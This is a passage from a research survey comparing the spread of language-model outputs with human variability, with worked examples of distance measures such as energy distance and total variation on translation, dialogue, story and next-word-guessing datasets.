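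*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) tries to limit this influence by keeping only pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, which leaves little time to read and imitate another story. Each story also had to have 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. These filters left 44 prompts with two pairs each. However, the upvote rule restricts the sample to stories that the forum's readers liked, and these may be more alike than the stories people write in general.

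### Careless and machine-written answers

Some references are mistakes or were written with little effort. In one of TurkCorpus's source sentences, *Saturday* is the title of a work about a neurosurgeon. A worker rewrote the sentence as "His next work at Saturday will be a successful Neurosurgeon." Any measure of distance between references counts this error as variation, although nobody would want a model to reproduce it.

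Random errors usually widen the spread. If one answer in ten is junk that matches nothing else, both answers in a pair are genuine only 81 per cent of the time, so the rate of agreement falls by almost a fifth. A worker who copies the source or repeats a stock answer narrows the spread.

Most of the collectors screened their data. Of the 100 people who took ASSET's qualification test, 42 passed. A second group of annotators checked and corrected the DailyDialog++ replies. Luke and Christianson corrected the students' spelling so that a typing error wouldn't count as a different word. This step involves a choice. According to *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020), an older collection of next-word guesses for newspaper texts in the Dundee Corpus came with two sets of human probabilities, one that accepts minor misspellings and one that doesn't.

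Real variation can also look like noise. *Learning to vary* (2025) lists 35 guesses for the word after "There are now rumblings that". Three people wrote "shake" and one wrote "tumble", which look careless but make sense if the rumblings are noises. People who wrote "someone" or "we" presumably took the rumblings to be rumours. The list also contains "ca", probably the first half of "can't", cut off by software. Cleaning the data would mean deleting "ca" but keeping "shake", which reflects a legitimate reading of the prompt.

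Cleaning can also make people look more varied than they are if it removes repeated answers. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) keeps all duplicate human outputs because they show how often people arrive at the same idea.

Crowd workers who secretly use a chatbot are a newer problem, and they probably lower the measured variability. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and AI-written answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The AI-written answers had an average semantic similarity of 0.535 to one another, against 0.347 for the human ones. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI help also made texts written by different people more alike. The five main datasets all appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are less likely than newer collections to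 have this problem.

### One person asked repeatedly, or many people asked once

Even a careful sample with one answer per person can't show whether each person is undecided or different people consistently give different answers. Suppose 60 per cent of the guesses for a word are "table" and 40 per cent are "counter". Each person might choose "table" 60 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent of people might always choose "table" and the rest always "counter". Both populations have the same human distribution.

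The difference can be expressed with two probabilities. Let W be the chance that two fresh answers from the same person differ, averaged over people, and let A be the chance that answers from two randomly chosen people differ. If each answer is an independent draw from that person's own distribution, then

A − W = Σ_y Varᵢ[pᵢ(y | x)],

where the variance measures how much people's probabilities for answer y differ from one another. A variance can't be negative, so variation across people is at least as large as variation within one person. In the example, A is 0.48 in both populations. W is also 0.48 if everyone is undecided, but it is 0 if everyone has a fixed answer.

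The translations, ASSET and the Provo Corpus measure variation across people, since each person gave one answer per input. WritingPrompts mostly does too. DailyDialog++ has both pairs of responses from different annotators and pairs from the same annotator, but the same-annotator pairs don't measure W, because the annotator wrote them as alternatives to each other and not as fresh answers.

The rope data probably mix the two kinds as well, since people in this task usually list several uses. Yang and colleagues had no participant identifiers, so when they split the answers into two groups for a human control, the same person's answers could appear in both. The groups would then look more alike than two separate groups of people, which sets too strict a standard for the model.

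Baan and colleagues (2023) note that their account of why outputs vary applies whether the outputs come from one person or several. The distinction matters for measurement, however, and Giulianelli and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not separate variation within one person from variation between people. Jacobs and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Roland and others as an unusual case in which each participant gave several completions.

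Indirect evidence suggests that people differ in stable ways. *Production vs Perception* (2021) used software to learn grammars from text and found that grammars learned from individual writers differed from one another more than grammars learned from the pooled writing of many people. These writers were not all responding to the same input, so the result doesn't show how much of the variation in a set of references comes from stable differences between people. *A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features* (2019), which concerns the diagnosis of cognitive disorders, describes variation within a single speaker at every level of language, from sounds to meaning. It also says that researchers had yet to fully quantify variation within and between healthy speakers for the features it covers.

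Measuring both for the same inputs would require asking each person more than once, with enough time in between for them to forget their first answer. A next-word task would suit this design, because participants could repeat a whole passage in a few minutes and researchers could count exact matches.

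## How can the spread of whole generated texts be compared with the spread of human texts?

Whole texts almost never repeat, so counting how often each one occurs reveals little. If ten people's replies to the message about the parcel and ten replies from a model have none in common, the total variation distance between the two lists is 1. The distance between the replies of two groups of ten people could easily be 1 as well, so it can't be used to tell a good model from a bad one.

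Collecting more texts hardly helps, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴸ different texts of L tokens. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, give the example of Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and often writes 250 tokens at a time. That makes about 10¹²⁷⁷ possible texts.

Comparing a single summary number, such as entropy, is also difficult. Researchers can estimate the entropy of a model's distribution by averaging the negative log probabilities of its samples, but Giulianelli and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the probability of each complete text. Methods such as top-k and nucleus sampling change those probabilities in ways that are hard to calculate. Estimating the entropy of human texts would require a faithful model of how people write, and researchers are still trying to find out whether one exists.

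Giulianelli and colleagues compare distances between pairs of texts, because two replies can be slightly or very different even if neither ever recurs. The typical difference between two people's replies gives a standard for the typical difference between two of the model's replies.

### Three kinds of pairs and three distances

Let k(y, y′) be the distance between two texts. For a given input, Y and Y′ are texts by two people, and Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two samples from the model. There are three kinds of pairs:

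- human variability, H = k(Y, Y′), between two human texts
- *self-variability*, M = k(Ŷ, Ŷ′), between two of the model's texts
- *cross-variability*, C = k(Ŷ, Y), between a model's text and a human one

Each pair gives a different distance, so H, M and C each have a distribution of distances for every input. If a model matches the human distribution, these three distributions are the same.

The results depend on what k measures, and Giulianelli and colleagues use three versions. The first counts the words in each text that have no match in the other and divides their combined number by the total number of words in both texts. The same calculation works for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. The second version applies it to parts of speech, usually in runs of two, so it measures differences in sentence structure. "Can I weigh it?" and "Can I see it?" differ in one word but have the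 same sequence of parts of speech, so their structural distance is 0.

The third version is meant to capture meaning. A separate neural network turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. "To whom?" and "Okay, can I get the address?" share no words, but a good network should place them fairly close together because both ask about the destination.

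### A small example by hand

Suppose three people answer the message about the parcel with "Can I weigh it?", "Can I see it?" and "What is the address?" A model produces "Where is it going?", "Where is it now?" and "Where is it from?" Every reply has four words, so each pair of replies has eight. In the first two human replies, only "weigh" and "see" are unmatched, so the word distance is 2/8, or 0.25. The third human reply shares no word with the other two.

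| Pairs | Word distances | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (H) | 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Two model samples (M) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One of each (C) | 0.75 in all nine pairs | 0.75 |

The simplest comparison is to subtract one average from the other. The average of M minus the average of H is −0.5, so the model's replies vary less than people's. The average of C minus the average of H is 0, even though the distances being averaged are quite different.

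The *Wasserstein distance* uses the whole list. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, explain it as the least work needed to move one pile of dirt into the shape of another. For single numbers, one sorts both lists, pairs the numbers in order and averages the gaps. The sorted lists for M and H differ by 0, 0.75 and 0.75, so their Wasserstein distance is 0.5. To compare C with H, one repeats each human distance three times so that both lists have nine entries. The gaps are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, three times each, and the distance is about 0.33.

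The sign of the difference of means shows whether a model varies too much or too little. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the size of that difference, and it also depends on how the values in each list are distributed. Giulianelli and colleagues report both because, for some inputs, the distribution of distances between texts had several peaks, which an average hides. They prefer the Wasserstein distance to total variation because it doesn't require sorting the measurements into bins.

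### The 2023 experiment

The experiment covered four of the datasets described earlier, with a different model for each:

| Task | Inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 500 | OpusMT |
| Simplification (ASSET) | 2,000 | Flan-T5-large, with further training on ASSET |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 759 | GPT-2 large, with further training on WritingPrompts |
| Dialogue (DailyDialog++) | 1,028 | DialoGPT |

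The researchers used ten model samples per input and up to ten human references, or five for dialogue. The paper describes the dialogue model as the medium-sized DialoGPT, but its results list a large version. Fernández also names the large version and adds that it was further trained on an older collection of the same kind of dialogues.

The researchers tried five decoding methods: unbiased sampling, lower temperatures, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and locally typical sampling. Locally typical sampling favours tokens whose surprisal (negative log probability) is close to its expected value under the model's next-token distribution, so it can exclude very predictable tokens as well as very unlikely ones.

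The human control splits the references for an input into two separate groups and measures the Wasserstein distance between the groups' lists of distances. Dialogue has no control because five references were too few to split.

The results concern these models, which were already modest in 2023, and not the chat assistants that followed. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports that the assistants' answers vary far less than people's, as measured by cosine distance.

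### Where the models varied too little or too much

Human translations and simplifications varied least. Of the two, translations varied more in words and meaning, while simplifications varied more in structure. Dialogue replies varied most on every measure, and many pairs of replies had no words in common. Stories varied nearly as much as dialogue replies in words and meaning, but only about as much as translations in structure.

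The table gives the average of M minus H with unbiased sampling. A negative number means that the model varied less than people.

| Task | Words | Parts of speech | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.249 | −0.152 | −0.129 |
| Simplification | −0.042 | −0.048 | −0.017 |
| Stories | −0.001 | +0.069 | +0.004 |
| Dialogue | +0.060 | +0.041 | +0.065 |

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the models vary too little in constrained tasks and too much in open-ended ones. The evidence is strongest for translation. In the worst cases, the ten samples were nearly or completely identical. Where the ten translators used six different phrases for "reacted cautiously", all ten samples from OpusMT contained *vorsichtig reagiert*, the most literal choice. The researchers mention that OpusMT was trained with label smoothing, a technique that reserves a little probability for every token and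 is known to distort random samples. Label smoothing on its own should make the samples more varied, so it is unlikely to explain why they vary too little.

Dialogue is a fairly convincing case of too much variation, because DialoGPT's replies varied more than people's on all three measures. The true gap may be larger, because some annotators wrote several replies to the same conversation, which probably raised the measured human variation. When one speaker had to take a business call, all five people replied with a brief agreement. DialoGPT mostly produced long statements, including "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". Here the model varied more because it did not produce the kind of reply the situation called for.

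The evidence that models vary too much is weaker for stories. GPT-2's stories varied more than people's in sentence structure, but only slightly more in words or meaning. The researchers also found that C was larger than H on all three measures, by 0.035 to 0.067, and took this as further evidence of too much variation. But C also grows when a model writes a different kind of story from people, however similar its own stories are to one another. Length may also explain part of the gap. The models stopped after 100 tokens, while the human stories average about 700, so unless the researchers shortened the human stories too, they were comparing openings with complete stories.

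A gap can also arise because people have context that the model lacks. For the history-book prompt, which involved a shared fictional world, the Wasserstein distance between C and H for meaning was above 0.3. But GPT-2 had only the prompt, without the other entries, so its wide spread may have been reasonable, and the mismatch doesn't show that it represented the prompt badly. A fair comparison would give the model the earlier entries or use people who hadn't seen them.

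A model's replies can be poor even when their distances match the human ones. In one dialogue that ends with a marriage proposal, DialoGPT's distances fitted the human ones well, yet its replies included "If you want to have a hug?" and an incoherent remark about the strength of a plot. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore present the method as a supplement to judging the quality of individual texts.

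### Did the decoding method matter?

The researchers report that most decoding methods had a similar, limited effect, based mainly on the Wasserstein distance between C and H. For words in translation, this distance was between 0.067 and 0.070 with every setting except a temperature of 0.5, which gave 0.126. For stories, it was between 0.050 and 0.053, except at a temperature of 0.5, where it was 0.087. The averages for unbiased sampling were all below 0.1 and not far from the human control, so the researchers conclude that generators "capture the space of plausible human productions well", though less well than another group of people would.

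Self-variability gives a less favourable result. These are the average Wasserstein distances for words with unbiased sampling:

| Task | M against H | C against H | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Simplification | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| Stories | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Dialogue | 0.095 | 0.083 | none |

In translation, OpusMT is fairly close to the human control on cross-variability, but on self-variability its distance from people is almost six times the distance between two groups of people. The effect of decoding also seems to depend on the measure. In simplification, changing from unbiased sampling to the strictest setting of typical sampling raised the distance between C and H from 0.048 to 0.069, but nearly tripled the distance between M and H, from 0.075 to 0.217.

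Cross-variability (C) can miss differences in how varied a model's texts are. For simplification, the average of C was 0.048 below that of H with both nucleus sampling at 0.9 and strict typical sampling. But M was 0.107 below H with nucleus sampling and 0.214 below with typical sampling, which is twice as large a shortage of variation. The claim that decoding matters little is therefore safer for the distance between models' texts and people's than for the variety of the models' texts.

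### Two wrong models that can pass

The reason is easier to see with a simpler distance. Let k be 0 if two answers are the same and 1 if they differ, and suppose that people answer a question "yes" or "no" equally often. Two people's answers then differ half the time, so H is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

A model that always answers "yes" also differs from a random person half the time. C has the same distribution as H, so the difference of means and the Wasserstein distance are both 0, and the model gets a perfect score on cross-variability although its answer never varies. A more complex distance might not help, because a text that resembles most human texts can be as close to them as they are to each other, or closer. OpusMT's translations follow this pattern.

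Now suppose a model answers "maybe" and "later" equally often. Two of its answers differ half the time, so M equals H. The model gets a perfect score on self-variability, although no person would give either answer.

Each model fails the other comparison, the first with an M of 0 and the second with a C of 1. Giulianelli and colleagues expect a good generator to match people on both M and C, so neither example refutes their method as a whole. But the examples show that a conclusion based on M or C alone can be badly wrong.

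Image captioning has produced the first kind of model in practice. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (Chan, Ni and colleagues, 2022) describes a photo for which five people wrote five captions, each with different details, such as a red robe or a man cooking. A leading captioning model, sampled ten times, produced "A woman sitting in a kitchen next to a man" every time. Most automatic measures score a caption by its similarity to the references, which favours a bland caption near the middle of them. Human captions often score below a model's on these measures, even though people rate the human captions higher.

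### One number that detects both

The *energy distance* combines all three averages:

energy distance = 2E[C] − E[M] − E[H],

where E is the average over pairs. (Statisticians sometimes give this name to its square root.) It is 0 when the model and people have the same distribution, because the three averages are then equal. In the yes-or-no example, it detects both faulty models:

| Model's answers | E[H] | E[M] | E[C] | Energy distance |
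|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" or "no", equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| always "yes" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "maybe" or "later", equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With the same-or-different distance, the formula simplifies to Σ (p(y) − q(y))², the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. This sum is 0 only if p(y) and q(y) are equal for every y, so with enough data, the comparison can detect any model whose probabilities are wrong. *AgentProv* (2026), which checks whether a company is secretly running a different AI agent from the one it advertises, uses the simplified formula to compare how often agents choose each tool.

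Giulianelli and colleagues did not report energy distances, but their published averages are enough to calculate them, since 2E[C] − E[M] − E[H] equals twice the average of C minus H, less the average of M minus H. With unbiased sampling, the results are:

| Task | Words | Parts of speech | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.186 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| Simplification | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
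| Stories | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.097 |
| Dialogue | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.093 |

Translation now has the largest gap on every measure, although it did well on cross-variability. Stories have nearly as large a gap in meaning, even though their self-variability in meaning almost exactly matched the human level. GPT-2's stories differed from one another about as much as people's did, but they were different kinds of stories.

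The result for simplification is very close to 0, probably in part because Flan-T5 had trained on simplifications from the same dataset. However, the decoding method matters a great deal here. For words, the energy distance rises from 0.003 with unbiased sampling to 0.012 with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and 0.118 with the strictest typical sampling. Cross-variability could not distinguish the last two methods.

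These figures are averages over hundreds of inputs, and small differences between them may be due to chance. In translation, even the two human groups differed by 0.023 in their average word distance. The difference between 0.003 and 0.186 is much too large to be explained by such variation.

### What the energy distance misses with embeddings

The energy distance is only as good as the distance between texts that goes into it. With cosine distance, it compares nothing but the average embeddings. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let u be the embedding of a model's text and v that of a human text. Their cosine distance is 1 − u·v, where u·v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If ū and v̄ are the average embeddings, then

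E[C] = 1 − ū·v̄,  E[M] = 1 − ū·ū,  E[H] = 1 − v̄·v̄,

and therefore

2E[C] − E[M] − E[H] = ū·ū + v̄·v̄ − 2ū·v̄ = ‖ū − v̄‖².

The energy distance here is the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two sets of texts, and two very different sets can have the same average. For example, if embeddings were compass directions, people's texts might point north or south equally often, and a model's east or west equally often. Both averages would be zero, so the energy distance would be 0 even though the model never produces a text that a person would write.

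A single average carries some information about spread, because widely scattered vectors have a shorter average than tightly bunched ones. That is why the cosine version detected OpusMT's lack of variety. But it can't distinguish between two sets of vectors that are spread differently and have the same average.

The algebra shows that when energy distance is computed with cosine distance, pairs of documents affect the result only through two averages. *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are* (2023) nevertheless uses this combination as its example of a measure that responds to whole distributions, on the grounds that the calculation involves every pair.

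One easy remedy is to use the straight-line distance between the arrows' tips, which for arrows of length 1 is the square root of twice the cosine distance. In the compass example, opposite directions are then 2 apart and neighbouring ones √2 apart, so the energy distance is 2√2 − 1 − 1, or about 0.83. With straight-line distance, the energy distance is 0 only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical.

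The other remedy is to keep the full list of distances, as Giulianelli and colleagues do. In the example, the cosine distance between two human texts is either 0 or 2, while the distance between a human text and a model text is always 1. The two lists have the same average, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 1. Their method therefore detects a difference that the cosine version of the energy distance misses, although the energy distance did better in the earlier examples.

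Neither remedy recovers information that the embedding discards. If a network gives "by sea" and "by air" nearly the same embedding, a model that only mentions one of them will look almost right even when the human texts mention both.

### Kernel scores for text

Much of the related work measures similarity instead of distance. A *kernel* is a function that gives two items a similarity score and meets certain mathematical conditions. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the average similarity within each of two sets with the average similarity between them. *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels* (2012) shows that energy distances and kernel distances coincide if the distance is of negative type, meaning that 2E[C] − E[M] − E[H] is never negative for any two distributions. Cosine distance and the same-or-different distance are both of negative type. *Efficient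 Speech Language Modeling via Energy Distance in Continuous Latent Space* (2025) notes that the result can still be 0 for two different distributions if the distance meets only this condition.

Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off between kernels while testing whether companies that run open models for customers had altered them. A same-or-different kernel can detect any change given enough samples, but small samples of long texts may contain no repeats. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. With ten samples for each of about 25 prompts, it detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials.

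This kernel cannot detect some differences, however much data there is. If people write "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, and a model writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, each position has the same word frequencies in both sets, so the discrepancy is 0. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the alterations they were looking for rarely have that form. When comparing models with people, it is harder to know in advance which differences matter.

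In 2022, Chan and colleagues compared sets of captions with sets of human references using two methods, a kernel on embeddings and a test that works with almost any measure of difference between texts. The second method takes two texts from one set and one from the other, and checks whether the distance between the two from the same set is the smallest, middle or largest of the three distances. If both sets come from the same distribution, each outcome should occur a third of the time. By a standard measure, the captioning model VLP beat another model, CLIPcap, and higher temperatures made both worse. The second method reversed the ranking at higher temperatures, where CLIPcap's varied captions were closer to the human set.

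A related quantity, the *energy score*, needs only one reference per input. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) gives the formula, in which y is the observed outcome:

energy score = E[k(Ŷ, y)] − ½E[k(Ŷ, Ŷ′)].

The first term is smaller when samples are close to the reference, and the second lowers the score when samples vary. Averaged over many references, the score is half the energy distance plus half of E[H]. In the yes-or-no example, the matching model scores 0.25, the one that always answers "yes" scores 0.5, and the one that answers "maybe" or "later" scores 0.75. Since E[H] is the same for every model, one reference per input is enough to rank models on a large dataset. But with a single reference, we can't tell how much of a score comes from people's own variability, so we can't tell how close the best model is to people.

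With a suitable distance, the energy score is a proper scoring rule like the log score, but it doesn't require the probability of any text. This also makes it useful for training. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains part of a language model with a rule of this kind because the model outputs lists of numbers whose probabilities can't be computed. *Efficient Speech Language Modeling* trains a speech model with the energy distance.

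Other researchers use the variability of a model's own outputs to predict mistakes. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) estimates a kernel version of entropy from a model's samples, without human references. On two question-answering datasets, this entropy predicted performance better than existing measures of uncertainty. That result concerns calibration to correctness, not to human variability.

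*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) extends the kernel comparison to more recent models, but compares 600 texts at a time rather than the texts for each input separately. It counts 67 features, such as past-tense verbs, in human and generated texts of five kinds, including stories from WritingPrompts. Texts from all seven models were farther from human texts than two sets of human texts were from each other. The generated texts generally varied less than the human ones in every kind except spoken conversation.

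Nieth and colleagues gave the models a different prompt for each text and pooled the results, so their results apply to each kind of writing as a whole. Matching a model's stories with the wrong prompts would not change its score. Detecting the mismatch would require comparing the model's texts with several human texts for the same prompt.

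## Do models' next-word probabilities match the words people guess?

Comparing single words avoids the main difficulty of comparing whole texts, which is measuring how similar two answers are. People often guess the same word, so researchers can count exact matches. In the Provo Corpus, about 40 students guessed each next word, and *Cloze Distillation* (Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy, 2020) reports an average of 15 different answers per context. After "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still", 79 per cent of the guesses were verbs, and the two most common were "closed" and "covered". Only 7 per cent of the students guessed "blocked", the word in the original text.

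The total variation distance (TVD) between the shares of the guesses and a model's probabilities then shows how closely the model matches people.

### From tokens to whole words

The students typed whole words, but a model gives probabilities to tokens, and the probability of a word's first token can be misleading. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, give the example of "carpet", which a model may split into "car" and "pet". The token "car" then begins both words, so its probability covers "carpet" as well as "car". To get the probability of the word "car" alone, one has to include the chance that the word ends there:

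P("car") = p(car) × p(next token starts a new word | car).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token "car" has a probability of 0.10. If the next token is "pet" 30 per cent of the time and otherwise starts a new word, the word "car" has a probability of 0.07 and "carpet" has a probability of 0.03, provided nothing else attaches to "carpet". Some vocabularies also contain "carpet" as a single token, so the word's full probability is the sum over all the ways of splitting it into tokens.

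Ilia and Aziz avoid this sum by sampling. Their program draws a run of tokens long enough to contain a whole word, joins them and keeps the first complete word. The share of samples that produce "carpet" is an estimate of the word's probability, however the model splits it into tokens. GPT-2 failed to produce a whole word in only 0.05 per cent of samples.

They also tried two other methods. One scores a fixed list of likely words, including all the human guesses, and rescales the scores to add up to one. The other compares only the first token of each word. Both gave similar results, so the findings don't seem to depend on the sampling method. However, models with different vocabularies split words differently, so it's unclear how to compare them using only first tokens.

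### The distance on the Provo Corpus

Ilia and Aziz tested the small version of GPT-2, BLOOM with its 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. To limit costs, they drew 40 samples per context from the two larger models and used only some of the contexts.

| Source of the predicted words | Contexts | Average TVD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,687 | 0.64 |
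| GPT-2 at temperature 0.5 | 2,687 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM | 669 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times for a word | 500 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 500 | 0.82 |
| A second group of people | 2,687 | 0.42 |

One minus the total variation distance (TVD) is the share of probability that two distributions have in common. GPT-2 overlaps with people by 36 per cent on average, while two groups of people overlap by 58 per cent. The realistic target for a model is the TVD between two groups of people, 0.42, rather than 0.

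BLOOM has over a thousand times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2, but its probabilities were only slightly closer to people's guesses. ChatGPT did worst. Ilia and Aziz saw very little variation when they asked it for one word at a time, so they also asked for a list. But a list of 40 different words gives each word a share of 1/40, even when half of all people would choose the same one. ChatGPT's score of 0.82 is therefore partly a result of asking for a list, and is weak evidence of how it would distribute its answers.

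To find out how much a difference of about 0.2 matters, Ilia and Aziz replaced GPT-2's distributions with those of a group of people in a random share of contexts. After they had replaced about 60 per cent, the distances were distributed much like those between two human groups. The average distance would still be about 0.51 at that point (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.42), and only replacing all of the distributions would bring it down to 0.42, so the remaining 40 per cent were not already as good as people's. The 60 per cent figure is a rough guide to the size of the gap, and depends on how close two sets of distances must be to count as similar.

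### Contexts where people disagree

GPT-2 matched people well where they nearly all agreed, for example when a verb needed a particular preposition, and did worst where their guesses varied most. Ilia and Aziz used a regression to predict GPT-2's distance from people in each context, and the best predictor was the distance between the two human groups. GPT-2 also tended to be further from people after adjectives and numbers, which nouns often follow, and closer after prepositions. The length of the context made no difference to GPT-2's distance from people.

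Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect model. If people's answers are spread over many words, two small samples from the same distribution will have few words in common. The regression therefore can't show how much of the larger distance in open contexts comes from GPT-2. The average gap of 0.22 between GPT-2 and the human control is better evidence, because small samples affect both.

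A model might choose different words from people but express the same thing. Ilia and Aziz tested this by grouping words first by part of speech and then by meaning, using word embeddings, and calculating the TVD over the groups. Merging words into groups can never increase a TVD, so the model's result still has to be compared with the TVD between people. As with exact words, GPT-2 was farther from people than people were from one another. Its mismatch is therefore more than a preference for different synonyms, although the software made some errors in tagging and grouping the words.

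### Training on many guesses

Ilia and Aziz suspect that models fail to match human variability because their training text rarely shows it. Most contexts occur only once in a training corpus, with a single next word. *Learning to vary* tested this explanation by training models on all the Provo guesses for each context. It used most of the passages for training and measured the results on unseen ones.

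For GPT-2, they replaced the single correct word in the usual training objective with the human shares:

loss = −Σ p_human(w | x) log q(w | x),

where q(w | x) is the model's probability for word w in context x. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters and earlier training to follow instructions, they repeated each context once for every guess. If ten students had guessed "the", the training data contained that context ten times with "the" as the answer. On average, this has much the same effect as the formula.

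| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None on Provo | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The author's words | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common guess for each context | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Human control | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the guesses closed about 85 per cent of the gap between Mistral and the human control, and about 35 per cent of the gap for GPT-2. Mistral's predictions became much more varied and included more of the words people guessed. GPT-2's predictions moved closer to people's guesses while becoming slightly more concentrated, so the training did more than make the models less certain.

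In a separate test on GPT-2 only, the researchers varied the number of guesses per context used for training. The distance between GPT-2's probabilities and people's guesses fell as the number rose to 16, and 32 guesses gave almost the same result as 16. A new dataset might therefore need fewer than Provo's 40 guesses per context for training, although GPT-2 had little room to improve, and Mistral gained more from the full range of answers.

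The third row of the table counts against the explanation that models need to be trained on variability. The most common guess is a single word per context, like the author's word, yet training on it produced 80 per cent of Mistral's total improvement and almost 90 per cent of GPT-2's. Identifying that guess requires several people's answers, but the models were not trained on the other answers. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from learning which words people tend to guess. Training on the full spread of guesses added a good deal for Mistral (0.563 to 0.499) and very little for GPT-2 (0.556 to 0.550).

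The training also made Mistral worse at answering factual questions. The researchers turned 55 questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about the first country to invade Poland in the Second World War, and drew 40 answers to each. Mistral's share of correct answers fell from 59.0 to 12.7 per cent. It fell to 22.9 per cent after training on the passages' original words, which involved no variability, so most of the loss came from training on Provo, whichever words were used. GPT-2's share rose from 3.2 to 4.1 per cent, too low for the change to mean much.

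The factual test is also rough. The prompt asked for "one plausible next word" rather than the right answer. Scoring required an exact match, and one of the printed answers misspells the name of Darth Vader's ship as "Devastor", so a model that spelled it correctly would have lost the point. The researchers advise caution because other features of the data or the training could have caused the drop.

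### Writing a word and guessing one

A passage's author chooses words to say something in particular, while a person guessing the next word has only the text so far. Language models are trained on authors' words. Their training loss is the log score on those words, which is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities equal the writers', and it does not reward the model for matching people's guesses. One word per context is enough, in principle, for a model to learn the distribution of writers' words, because it can combine what it learns from many similar contexts.

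Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, measured how much the distribution of words people guess can differ from the distribution of words writers use. They chose 300 four-word sentence openings that each occur at least 250 times in a trillion-word corpus of web text, often enough to count how writers continue them. They then asked students to continue the same openings and analysed the answers from 134 students.

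| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| | early | 13% | none |
| | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| | fall | 2.3% | 19% |
| After a cup of | coffee | 40% | 28% |
| | tea | 39% | 61% |
| | hot | 3% | none |

These examples put a lower limit on the TVD. "Summer" and "fall" account for 51 per cent of the students' answers but only 6.5 per cent of the web text, so a model that matched web writers exactly would have a TVD of at least 0.44 from the students on that opening. On "He played a key" the TVD would be at least 0.52. Smith and Levy presumably chose examples with clear differences, but the overall agreement was also only moderate, with a correlation between the two sets of log probabilities of 0.52 for web text and 0.59 for a corpus of books.

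The students' answers differed systematically from the corpus. Smith and Levy modelled the share of students who gave a word as proportional to its corpus share raised to a power, with adjustments for properties of the word. The best-fitting power was 0.79, which flattens the distribution as a temperature of about 1.27 (1/0.79) would. Students also preferred familiar words and words that the opening brings to mind. For example, reading "winter" makes people think of "fall", but writers usually write "fall and winter" rather than "winter and fall".

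Smith and Levy's participants had to continue the sentence naturally, whereas Provo's had to predict the next word. Provo's instruction may narrow the spread of guesses, so they may not be flatter than real writing. The web corpus also has faults, including repeated spam and a different population of writers. We therefore can't apply the exact size of the difference to Provo, but it shows that even a model whose probabilities exactly matched real writing could be far from people's guesses.

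### Scoring against the author's word

The Provo Corpus includes the word the author wrote in each context, which is enough to measure calibration to correctness. A prediction counts as right if its most probable word is the one the author wrote. This is the same test as scoring against a randomly chosen person, except that the person is the author. Ilia and Aziz found an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.02 for GPT-2. When they used the share of students who guessed each word as its predicted probability, the ECE was 0.14.

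Ilia and Aziz take this to mean that ECE is unreliable, because it ranks GPT-2 above people. But the general argument against ECE is strongest when the majority answer counts as correct, and here the target is a word that someone wrote. If writers and guessers had the same distribution, the students' shares should be well calibrated apart from chance errors. Chance explains some of the 0.14, since 40 guesses give only rough estimates of the shares. But one would also expect this result if guessing and writing are different processes and GPT-2 has learned about writing.

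Lowering GPT-2's temperature to 0.5 brought its predictions slightly closer to people's guesses but made its confidence a much worse guide to what authors write. Its average distance from the guesses fell from 0.64 to 0.61, while its ECE against the authors' words rose from 0.02 to 0.35.

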